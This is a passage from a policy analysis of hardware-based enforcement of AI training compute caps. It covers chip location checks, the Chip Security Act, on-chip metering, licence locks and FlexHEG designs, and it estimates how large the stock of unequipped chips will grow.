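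This limit seems to come from the product, not from the H100 itself. Transformer reports that researchers have used ordinary rented Google servers to demonstrate ping-based verification on H100s. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the magazine that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside the processors. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* likewise argues that Nvidia would only need to update the firmware, the basic software that runs on the chip. IAPS thought this might take as little as six months, whereas a change to the chip's design typically takes two or three years.

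Even a free update helps only if owners install it. Smugglers will refuse, and so would most buyers of smuggled chips. Honest owners may also hesitate to run a supplier's software on every server or let it send data to an American company. China's cyberspace regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as secret backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Some military and corporate sites keep their machines off the internet, so their chips could not answer a ping.

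Nvidia can pressure companies that want more chips, but it has much less influence over a company that already has all it needs or bought its chips second-hand. A government could require owners on its territory to install the location check and fine those who refuse. The chip itself wouldn't enforce this, because an H100 that never answers a ping trains models as fast as one that does. IAPS compares location checks with the registers that phone networks use to block stolen handsets, but blocking works on phones because they need an outside network to be useful, which AI chips don't.

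### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of checking compulsory for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a House version has backers from both parties. According to CSIS, the original text would require the most advanced AI chips to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export, which could include software that authenticates the chip and regular check-ins with a server. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and the requirement would start 180 days after the bill became law.

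The bill would let companies use site inspections or sworn declarations instead of pings, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site summarising an MIT Technology Review report. A sworn declaration is easier to fake than a timed, signed reply. If companies could choose it, the bill might add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Its best chance of passing is probably as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as essential. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a package of amendments has already added a companion version to the Senate's defense bill. But a Reuters report from the start of December, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard,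 describes lawmakers as still wanting to attach the measure. These accounts can both be true, because the House and Senate have to agree on a final text. As of early December, the bill was not law.

The industry has opposed it on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements new, untested and "potentially infeasible". But according to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course the company could do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

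Foster has an interest in the bill and no document to support his account. Better evidence is that Nvidia now requires foreign customers to use software that it says verifies a chip's location. That makes it hard to call location verification "infeasible" for recent chips, but it does not show that the industry could cover every exported chip within 180 days.

Other critics object to the consequences of tracking. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that mandatory tracking is not yet viable and risks doing more harm than good. Some opponents expect foreign buyers to turn to suppliers such as Huawei if American chips carry tracking features. That would hurt Nvidia and make a cap harder to enforce, since chips from a supplier outside the system would be harder to trace.

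The Act also gives the government no way to stop a diverted chip from working. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the bill forbids kill switches and geofencing. However, the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could therefore still add one voluntarily, but enforcers could not count on it.

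### What location adds to a cap

Location checks would reduce the hidden stock of chips and reveal it sooner. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said on 30 November that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia late the previous year. With compulsory weekly pings, those chips would have stopped giving acceptable replies within a week of leaving Malaysia, and investigators would have had most of a 100-day training run to act.

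They would also have had to sort through many innocent cases. Suppose a register covers 5 million H100s and 1 percent of them do not respond at any given time because of repairs, faults or network problems. Those 50,000 chips would be about 170 times the number needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and enough to pass 10^26. Enforcing a low cap would therefore require tracing almost every unresponsive chip, while a cap of 10^27 would require looking only for very large groups of them. The checks would also miss unregistered chips.

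A ping is also too imprecise to identify a building. To confirm that a chip is within one kilometre, a server would need to receive the chip's reply in less than 7 millionths of a second, and the chip probably needs far longer just to sign it. A state in an agreement could move chips from a declared data center to a secret one in the same city and still pass the test. Pings are much better at showing that chips have not crossed a distant border, so they would mainly help members keep chips away from states and groups outside the agreement.

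Even a perfect location check does not show what a chip is computing. IAPS suggests that a large cluster in one region might indicate training and give a rough idea of the model's size, but the number of chips only sets an upper limit on how much training is possible. A domestic developer could break a cap with every chip where it should be. So could a cloud customer, like the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with their data in March 2025, whose rented servers would have passed every location check.

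A country enforcing a cap could add its own penalties, such as cutting power to a site whose chips stopped responding to location checks, but this works only where its police can reach the site. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would build part of the penalty into the chip by requiring advanced processors to verify an operating licence before connecting.

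## Measuring and limiting computation on the chip

Enforcers could meter the work of a chip that is in the right place. Metering each chip would not be enough, because a cap limits the operations that go into a whole model and each chip does only a small part of a large run. A group of 290 H100s can train a model of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, but each chip might do just as many operations answering customers' questions for that long. Enforcing a cap through the hardware therefore requires counting each chip's operations, adding up the counts of all the chips that worked on the same model, and distinguishing training from inference.

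*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a developer could cheat if any of these safeguards were missing. The developer could declare that 80 percent of a data center is running finished models (inference) when the whole site is training a new one. It could also report the stages of a single run as several unrelated runs. The chips' operations would reveal little, since training and inference both consist largely of matrix multiplication.

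### Counters that chips already have

The H100's performance counters record how many floating-point operations it has done, how much data has crossed its links and how much power it has drawn. Ansari, citing a report by the American research institute RAND, explains that a designer could add logic that stops the chip when a counter reaches a maximum set by a licence. This is the cheapest of the designs because the chip already has most of the circuitry.

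The counters are also the easiest to undermine. Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, and their readings pass through firmware, so an owner who controls the machine may be able to falsify them. Ansari considers this approach the weakest against a dishonest owner and suggests it for domestic rules that cooperative cloud providers would follow. The counters are in commercial use, but nobody has published a version that would withstand an owner determined to cheat.

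### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each new chip. Each block controls some simple but necessary task, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip, and works in four steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licences.
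2. The issuer signs the number with a private key. The signature is a licence that works only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse it.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block lets through. At zero, the block stops doing its task, and the chip's results become useless if enough blocks stop.

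The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie makes "off" the default because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is a tight budget, since payment cards and similar devices need extra circuitry to keep attackers from disturbing or spying on them. Even if each block were five times as large, all 10,000 would use less than 2.5 percent of the chip's transistors.

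An owner with a good laboratory could try to edit the circuits or disrupt the licence check by disturbing the power supply. Petrie expects that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging neighbouring circuits. Unlocking the 17 Rubins that can reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit training would therefore take at least 85,000 successful edits, which would be very laborious even for a state. Attacks that work on every chip at once are more worrying, such as a design flaw, a change secretly made at the factory or theft of the private key. Petrie would use several types of block, take apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes, and require several parties to sign each licence.

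Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret non-state project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Stopping such a project would be enough to enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, since 10,000 H100s can do only 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But the strictest caps would require stopping much smaller groups.

This design is better at blocking a chip's use than at measuring it. Each allowance limits the work of one chip, and nothing records which model the work was for. An issuer could set allowances low enough that no group of chips could exceed the cap, but keeping 10,000 H100s below a combined 10^24 FLOP in a year would limit each to only 28 hours at full speed. Petrie leaves workload-specific licences and logs of each chip's activity to future work, and the paper describes no prototype.

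### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

A third design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is intended to count operations across many chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in work commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. A small "guarantee processor", housed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, would monitor the data going in and out and sign statements about what the chip has done. The processor could certify only that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, which would keep the exact figure and the training method secret.

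Petrie and Aarne describe how the processors could add up the operations behind one model:

1. Every chip restarts with its memory cleared, and its guarantee processor starts a log at zero.
2. The processor records the chip's operations in the log as it works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a copy of the whole log.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and, for those already there, keeps the higher count.

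The log lists each chip separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the data the chips exchange. A full description of every calculation would grow by about a gigabyte per second in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

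A developer could evade the cap by stopping a run just below it, saving the model and loading it into restarted chips as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or else delay the data for months. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP by restarting would take at least 30 months.

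The log counts everything that could have contributed to a result, so it also grows when the chips only run finished models. At 40 percent utilisation, a linked group of 128 H100s would take 226 days of answering questions to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and its operator could restart the chips before then. A site that linked 50,000 H100s for the same work would have to restart them every 14 hours. Operators would therefore need to keep inference in small groups of chips, much as they would under the network limits that Scher and Thiergart propose.

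The log may miss work that never leaves the chip. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts at producing training examples, which a chip might discard without sending. This matters for reinforcement learning, where a model may make many attempts for each one that the developer uses.

The guarantee processor also needs a reliable count of the computation done by the chip beside it. This count might come from the same performance counters, the instructions the chip receives or its power use. To check that the chip's reports are accurate, the processor could repeat a random sample of its calculations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor with 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's power could double-check one of that chip's 192 processing units.

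Encrypting the data so that nobody could alter them in transit would slow the chip somewhat. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encryption would take about 0.5 percent of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3 percent for the fast links between neighbouring chips and 11 percent for traffic to the chip's memory. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead. Ansari still considers the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through another processor an open question.

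The sealed case is the hardest part to build. It has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip and still detect a drill or probe. If anyone breaks in, it should erase the chip's secret keys and perhaps destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne know of four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although somebody broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne expect states could probably defeat the best cases now available, but cannot say how much it would cost to defeat each one.

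A larger case would be easier to build, but breaking into it would free more chips. Someone who opened a case holding 72 Rubins would have enough chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, even in 16-bit arithmetic. Faults are another problem, because a technician who opened the case to fix one would look like an attacker.

Petrie and Aarne mention an existing FlexHEG prototype that measures power use in fine detail, only a small part of the full design. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the guarantee-processor design or Petrie's security blocks, or tested either against physical attack.

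### Operating licences

Operating licences, which Representative Foster's planned bill would require, could limit how much computation a chip performs. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme in which a licence is a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Under this scheme, a chip that has used up that amount shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. Owners could receive licences on a storage device, so chips would not have to be online.

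RAND proposed a version in 2024 under which a chip without a valid licence would fall to about 1 percent of its normal performance. Ansari describes the proposal and compares it to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for paying customers. At 1 percent, breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 unlicensed H100s instead of 290. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. If all of those chips had worked this way, they would have done the work of only 6,600. Any chip whose owner defeated the lock would do as much work as 100 locked chips.

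Licences must also be small enough for the issuer to refuse the next one before a forbidden run is complete.

| Running time that one licence covers | FLOP that 1,000 H100s could do | FLOP that 50,000 H100s could do |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 3.5 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| One week | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

(All figures assume 40 percent utilisation.)

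Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop lawful work. This is reasonable under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but under a cap of 10^24 FLOP a large site could finish a forbidden run before even a one-day licence expired.

The issuer can punish a breach by refusing to renew a licence, but it also needs a way to detect the breach. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors renew licences only after seeing evidence that the chips' recent work obeyed the rules. Without a working meter, that evidence would have to come from records and inspectors.

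Petrie argues in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that existing chips could support licences within a year through a firmware update if they already reject unauthorised firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure permanent memory. Public documents suggest that the H100 meets all three conditions. A firmware lock would lack the thousands of backups in Petrie's later design, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes make it accept altered firmware. As with location checks, an owner could also decline to install the update.

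### What Nvidia's attestation proves

Confidential computing is the closest thing to a compute meter that developers can already use. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip uses it to sign attestation reports. Petrie and Aarne describe how companies such as EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are extending this to training. The processors use their keys to sign a record of the program and data that a machine loads, so an auditor with the full logs can confirm that they match the work the machine did. The auditor could then calculate the number of operations from the program and the amount of data.

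In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server, but a large training run needs many. Petrie and colleagues reported around the same time that it could not yet cover a workload spread over several GPUs, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. Ansari repeated the limitation in April 2026, citing that year-old paper, so the statement is weak evidence about the Blackwell and Rubin systems Nvidia now sells. An enforcer should ask for a demonstration on a whole cluster before relying on attestation for those systems.

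Even attestation that covered a whole cluster would verify only the jobs a developer chose to log. A company could provide accurate signed logs for its lawful jobs and run a forbidden one with attestation switched off. Inspectors would still need compute accounting to detect the unlogged job. The signatures would mainly save them from rerunning the logged jobs to check that they were real.

Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from each other and from the cloud provider. According to Ansari, RAND found that the features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attacks. Researchers have published a series of attacks on SGX, Intel's older version of the technology. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

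### Ansari's ranking of 20 mechanisms

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and by how useful they would be in four settings, including a multilateral treaty. The table gives examples and shows which ones Ansari places at the core of a treaty's verification system.

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples | Core of a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, export controls, inspection | Inspection |
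| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registers, controls on chip factories | Controls on chip factories |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches | All four |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Approval of each training run by several governments' keys | None |

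(A few mechanisms appear at more than one level in Ansari's ranking, depending on the version.)

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. This is true of four of the six core mechanisms, but inspection is ready now and factory controls are partly ready. The four unready mechanisms matter most to states that would refuse to admit inspectors.

The ratings are one engineer's judgement, based on published work. Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, and notes that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. At least one rating is probably out of date, because Ansari placed software location checks in the near-term group in April 2026 and Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence. That release does not make on-chip metering any more ready.

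Scher and Thiergart guessed in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years. Ansari found that nobody had fabricated one by April 2026, which suggests a lack of money or commitment, although the engineering may be harder than Scher and Thiergart thought. CNAS (2024) urged the US government to fund such research, for instance through the defence research agency DARPA, and to reward chipmakers by exempting chips with these features from new export restrictions. A funded programme to build complete devices and let hostile laboratories attack them would be a better reason to raise Ansari's rating than this recommendation or the FlexHEG studies that the British agency paid for.

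### Objections to control from a distance

Chip owners have good reason to worry that security hardware will be insecure. Petrie acknowledges that a faulty block could stop lawful work. Someone who stole the signing keys could unlock chips, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie's blocks would also send out about 10 kilobytes of data with each licence request, which might alarm the operator of a site deliberately isolated from outside networks.

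Supporters propose publishing the guarantee processor's design. The processor is far smaller than an AI chip and contains no valuable trade secrets, so outsiders could examine the design and check random samples of the processor against it. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from open security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. They would also keep the circuits that destroy a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. These measures would make a hidden weakness less likely, but a state could still worry about one added at the factory, especially if a rival made the chip.

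Governments object more strongly to giving another country an off-switch. Ansari notes that the few states that produce advanced chips, chiefly the United States, would hold most of this power, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. The usual reply is to share control. Petrie and Aarne propose chips that accept a rule change only if a set number of governments have signed it.

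Governments that share control of licences still face a difficult choice about how many signatures a renewal should need. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can stop everyone's chips by refusing. If three must sign, chips stop only when three governments refuse. If one signature is enough, a government can always renew its own companies' licences, so the lock can't restrain companies it wants to protect. If only two rivals hold keys, such as the United States and China, either each can stop the other's chips or neither can.

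Governments could avoid this choice by leaving out the off-switch. Petrie and colleagues describe a version of FlexHEG that only produces evidence, and argue that it would give states no new power to coerce. They admit that a binding set of international rules might look like a violation of sovereignty and could be less stable. But a version without an off-switch depends on governments' willingness to punish a breach.

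Such hardware could also help a government spy on its citizens and companies. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate work. The FlexHEG concept was partly meant to avoid this. As first proposed, its chips would check compliance themselves and send nothing to any authority, which would not need to know who owned them. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions would need occasional inspections and therefore a register of owners and locations. They also doubted that a design could prevent later updates from making chips report to the authorities. They reply that determined states can already carry out extensive surveillance. That is true, but a device in every chip would make surveillance cheaper.

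Ansari argues that for companies and criminal groups, the hardware need only make cheating more expensive than compliance. Most of these designs would fail against a state with unlimited access to its own chips, and against such a state he would accept tamper evidence instead. Petrie and Aarne agree that a case that only shows damage is enough for checking past work, but guaranteeing future behaviour would require one that disables the chip when someone breaks in.

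Tamper evidence works better for high caps than for low ones. A state that opened the cases on 29,000 H100s would need about 100 days to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, so monthly inspections would probably find the damage in time. With 50,000 opened H100s, however, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours, long before an inspector returned. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently send a signal that its case is intact, which would shorten the delay in detecting tampering if somebody investigated every missing signal at once. These measures would not stop a state that can make its own chips from leaving the agreement and producing chips without the devices.

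## Estimating how long unequipped chips will matter

No AI chip sold so far has a compute meter or lock that a treaty could rely on, and factories are still making more of these unequipped chips. How long these chips will matter depends on when equipped chips go on sale and how many unequipped ones exist by then.

### Published timetables

Most published timetables go back to a January 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the think tank CNAS. Ansari cites it for an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another 4 years before enough equipped chips were in use. The notes to an earlier draft treaty, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, cite the report for a development time of two to five years. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post that counts its dates from early 2026, cites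 it for four to eight years.

The figures differ because Aarne, Fist and Withers gave separate estimates for different opponents. They estimated two to five years for hardware that could withstand a capable state that would face major consequences if caught cheating, and four to eight years for fully tamper-proof hardware. Ansari does not say which opponent the shortest range assumes. A treaty between the United States and China would need at least the hardware estimated at two to five years, so Ansari's total of six to eight years or more is probably too short for such a treaty.

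The table shows when each kind of hardware could be in wide use if work started in January 2027.

| Source | Hardware | Development | Spread | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | On-chip mechanisms in general | 18 months to 4 years | 4 years | Mid-2032 to 2035 |
| If Anyone Builds It | Resists a state that fears getting caught | 2 to 5 years | 4 years | 2033 to 2036 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-proof, at major data centers | 3 to 7 years | 3 to 5 years | 2033 to 2039 |

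The forum post subtracts a year from the CNAS estimate for progress since 2024, but its author is quite unsure about this. The treaty notes make no such adjustment, because their writers knew of no significant progress in more than a year. The post also points out that the CNAS report gives no costs and seems to assume that chip companies would lead the work. So far, those companies have left tamper protection mostly to small outside projects. The FlexHEG projects, which aim to build a guarantee processor in a sealed case, received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. According to the post, none of them was still active when the post was published, although two startups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were working on physical protection for existing servers.

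All of these dates are estimates of what is feasible with substantial funding and cooperation from chip companies. The post adds another year because companies will probably wait for a government to write the rules.

### What sets the minimum for a new chip

A feature inside a chip has to follow the chip's development schedule. Designers decide which circuits the chip will contain, then engineers write the logic, check it in simulation and lay it out for the factory. The factory makes a first batch, and if tests reveal a fault, the engineers correct the layout and wait for another batch. After volume production starts, other companies still have to attach memory, build the chips into servers and install them. *Largest AI Data Center* allows three months between the sale of a chip and its first use.

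A feature that misses one generation must wait for the next. Nvidia introduces a new architecture about every one to two years, according to the forum post. Epoch AI records that the H100's generation launched in late 2022 and that sales of its successor, Blackwell, took off in early to mid-2025. Rubin chips began shipping only recently, so the design of their successor is probably well advanced. IAPS estimated that changing a chip's design takes two to three years. By that estimate, circuits that a government ordered today would reach customers between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. The 18-month figure is plausible only for something simpler, such as a firmware update or a separate device.

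Outside laboratories would also need time to attack the security circuits before production starts. If someone found a flaw afterwards, it would already be in millions of chips.

As a rough check, Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to become widespread, close to the four years that Aarne, Fist and Withers assumed. But developers adopted those formats because they made training cheaper, which a meter would not do, so chip companies would need a legal requirement to include one.

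### The stock of chips today

Using Epoch AI's data, *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. This number measures computing capacity, though Koopmanschap and Barten cite it as a count of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines one H100-equivalent as the 8-bit speed of one H100 and reports that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

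The stock is much larger now. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 percent of a total of about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that rate held through 2026, this year's sales would total about 33 million H100-equivalents, and the stock at the end of the year would be about 53 million. That would be 2.6 times the stock a year earlier, the same growth in compute capacity that Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November.

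American law reaches most of this stock. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. It also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

An American rule on new chips would have to cover several chip designers. More than a third of the capacity sold in the last quarter of 2025 came from companies other than Nvidia, mainly Google, which designs its own chips and has them made through Broadcom. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

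No American rule would reach chips that Chinese companies design and make. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei produced 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The total of 710,000 is about 3.5 percent of the world's stock, but at 40 percent utilisation it could do 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than any proposed cap allows. The US Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 was only 200,000 chips, against the 800,000 behind Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had relied on imported parts. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts deliveries by all Chinese makers at 1.65 million AI chips.

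### A model of the unequipped stock

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of g each year, and after T years every new chip is equipped. The unequipped stock stops growing at that point, when it is g^T times today's. After another n years, the whole stock is g^n times its size at the changeover, so unequipped chips make up 1/g^n of it.

If g is 2.5, the unequipped share falls to 40 percent one year after the changeover, 16 percent after two years and 3 percent after four. Almost the whole stock would therefore be equipped by the end of the four-year spread that Aarne, Fist and Withers assumed.

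If chips with governance hardware start shipping in a year and a half, the stock of unequipped chips will be about four times today's, or 210 million H100-equivalents. If they take four years, it will be 39 times today's, or 2.1 billion. Each month of delay adds about 8 percent to the stock. An error of 1.5 times in Epoch AI's estimate of today's stock would change these totals about as much as a five-month delay.

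The figure for four years is probably too high. A 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubins, and at that efficiency 2.1 billion H100-equivalents would need about 600 gigawatts, more than the average electricity use of the entire United States. Growth could continue at this rate until 2030 only if chips became much more efficient or electricity supply grew extremely fast. Epoch AI already sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

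The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates, starting from 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

| Growth | Unequipped stock, changeover in mid-2028 | Unequipped stock, changeover at end of 2030 | Years after changeover until 90 percent of chips are equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 320 million | 6.3 billion | 1.9 |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 210 million | 2.1 billion | 2.5 |
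| Sales grow 1.5-fold a year | 140 million | 460 million | About 5 |
| Sales stay at the 2026 level | 100 million | 190 million | 28 or more |

(All figures are in H100-equivalents and assume that no chip retires.)

The first row uses Epoch AI's average growth rate for total capacity since 2022. If growth slows, there will be fewer unequipped chips at the changeover, but they will remain a large part of the stock for much longer. A government that expects the AI boom to cool should therefore be less confident that new chips will soon outnumber old ones.

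Retirement changes these results less than one might expect. Epoch AI does not subtract worn-out chips from its totals. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial, and that the past two years' sales would make up most of the stock even if chips never wore out. Suppose every chip stops working after exactly five years. With 2.5-fold growth, most of the unequipped stock would be nearly new at the changeover, so 84 percent of it would still be running three years later and 60 percent after four years. None would be running after five.

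Chips don't stop being useful at a fixed age. Companies often retire them because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and the old ones can be sold. These sales could move chips from a few large owners, whom inspectors can easily watch, to many small ones. Someone training a forbidden model would also accept the higher electricity bill that comes with old chips.

### Whether new chips make old ones irrelevant

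One argument for waiting for equipped chips is that, at present growth rates, unequipped chips will make up a sixth of the stock within two years of the changeover and will hardly matter. This argument works for policies that aim to keep one country ahead of another, because a country with only old chips would fall steadily behind one that was buying new ones.

A compute cap has to be judged by the number of unequipped chips rather than their share of the total, because 290,000 H100s can reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days however many other chips exist. That is one in 180 of the chips in today's stock. If new chips began carrying governance hardware in mid-2028, it would be one in 720 of the unequipped stock, and if they began at the end of 2030, one in 7,100. The later the change, the more chips a cheat could choose from, and the more complete a register enforcers would need to notice the missing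 ones.

Better training methods would make this worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, about 3,600 H100s could match by the end of 2030 what 290,000 can do today. That is one in 580,000 of the unequipped stock in the 2030 case. Their draft's restrictions on research into training methods would reduce this effect if they worked.

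Old chips use more electricity for the same work, which is a drawback for anyone trying to evade a cap. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would draw about 290 megawatts on H100s but only about 43 on Rubins in 8-bit arithmetic, so a large hidden site would be easier to find if the only unequipped chips left were old ones. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP this hardly matters, because the H100s would draw about 0.3 megawatts, no more than an ordinary commercial building might, so unequipped chips will matter for longest under the strictest caps.

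Governments could limit the problem before any equipped chip exists by requiring sellers to register every chip from now on. In the model, about three-quarters of the unequipped stock would be chips not yet sold if the changeover came in mid-2028, and about 97 percent would be if it came at the end of 2030. With a register, enforcers would have to search only for chips sold before it began, about 53 million H100-equivalents, however long the governance hardware took to develop. Registered chips could still disappear, but enforcers would know which ones were missing. A deadline would also tempt buyers to stock up on unequipped chips, and the register would show who was doing so.

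### Adding features to chips already in use

Firmware updates are the fastest way to reach existing chips. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, Aarne, Fist and Withers say that less secure but potentially workable options could be ready in months. That fits the estimates for location checks and licences on the H100, both of which owners can avoid by declining the update.

The second option is to attach a separate device. Scher and Thiergart considered the version of FlexHEG that they expected to take two years to develop especially promising because engineers could fit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, apparently without a finished device.

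Once a device exists, installation could be quick. The treaty notes suggest one to two years if governments are already tracking the chips. The forum post cites a FlexHEG study that estimates two to four years if integration goes smoothly. Labour should not be the obstacle. If each chip took one hour, 3,500 technicians could in one year equip all 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. It would be harder to design a device for each kind of chip and server, because their connections and cooling differ.

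According to the post, retrofitted devices that show tampering should be feasible at wide scale around 2029 to 2033, three or four years earlier than tamper-proof chips, which it puts at 2032 to 2037. However, a device that technicians add after manufacture is easier to attack than one built into the chip, and a government that refuses to admit inspectors could not use retrofitted devices.

Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so they could retrofit most of it, but they would have to visit many buildings. *Largest AI Data Center* reports that Epoch AI's catalogue of the biggest sites covered only 5.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, 26 percent of the world's capacity. If ownership shares have stayed the same, the 29 percent held by other owners now comes to about 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips could do more than 50 runs of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and a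 retrofitting programme would reach their owners last.

Retrofitting also has to outpace sales. If a programme took two years and companies kept selling unequipped chips at the present rate of growth, it would end with six times as many unequipped chips as it started with. The forum post suggests banning the production of unequipped chips alongside any retrofit. The ban could begin once the add-on device was ready, without waiting for a redesigned chip.

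Replacing or scrapping the old chips would be more secure but much more expensive. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware between February 2022 and October 2025 was about $264 billion, according to figures Epoch AI compiled, and a government that ordered owners to destroy their chips would face claims on that scale from Nvidia's customers alone. The post estimates that reproducing the capacity of major data centers would take three to five years. With 2.5-fold growth, new sales would match the whole unequipped stock in nine months. If sales stayed at their 2026 level, this would take three to six years, so the post's estimate implies a market that has almost stopped growing. Either way, the replaced chips would remain a danger until someone destroyed them.

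### Ansari's closing window

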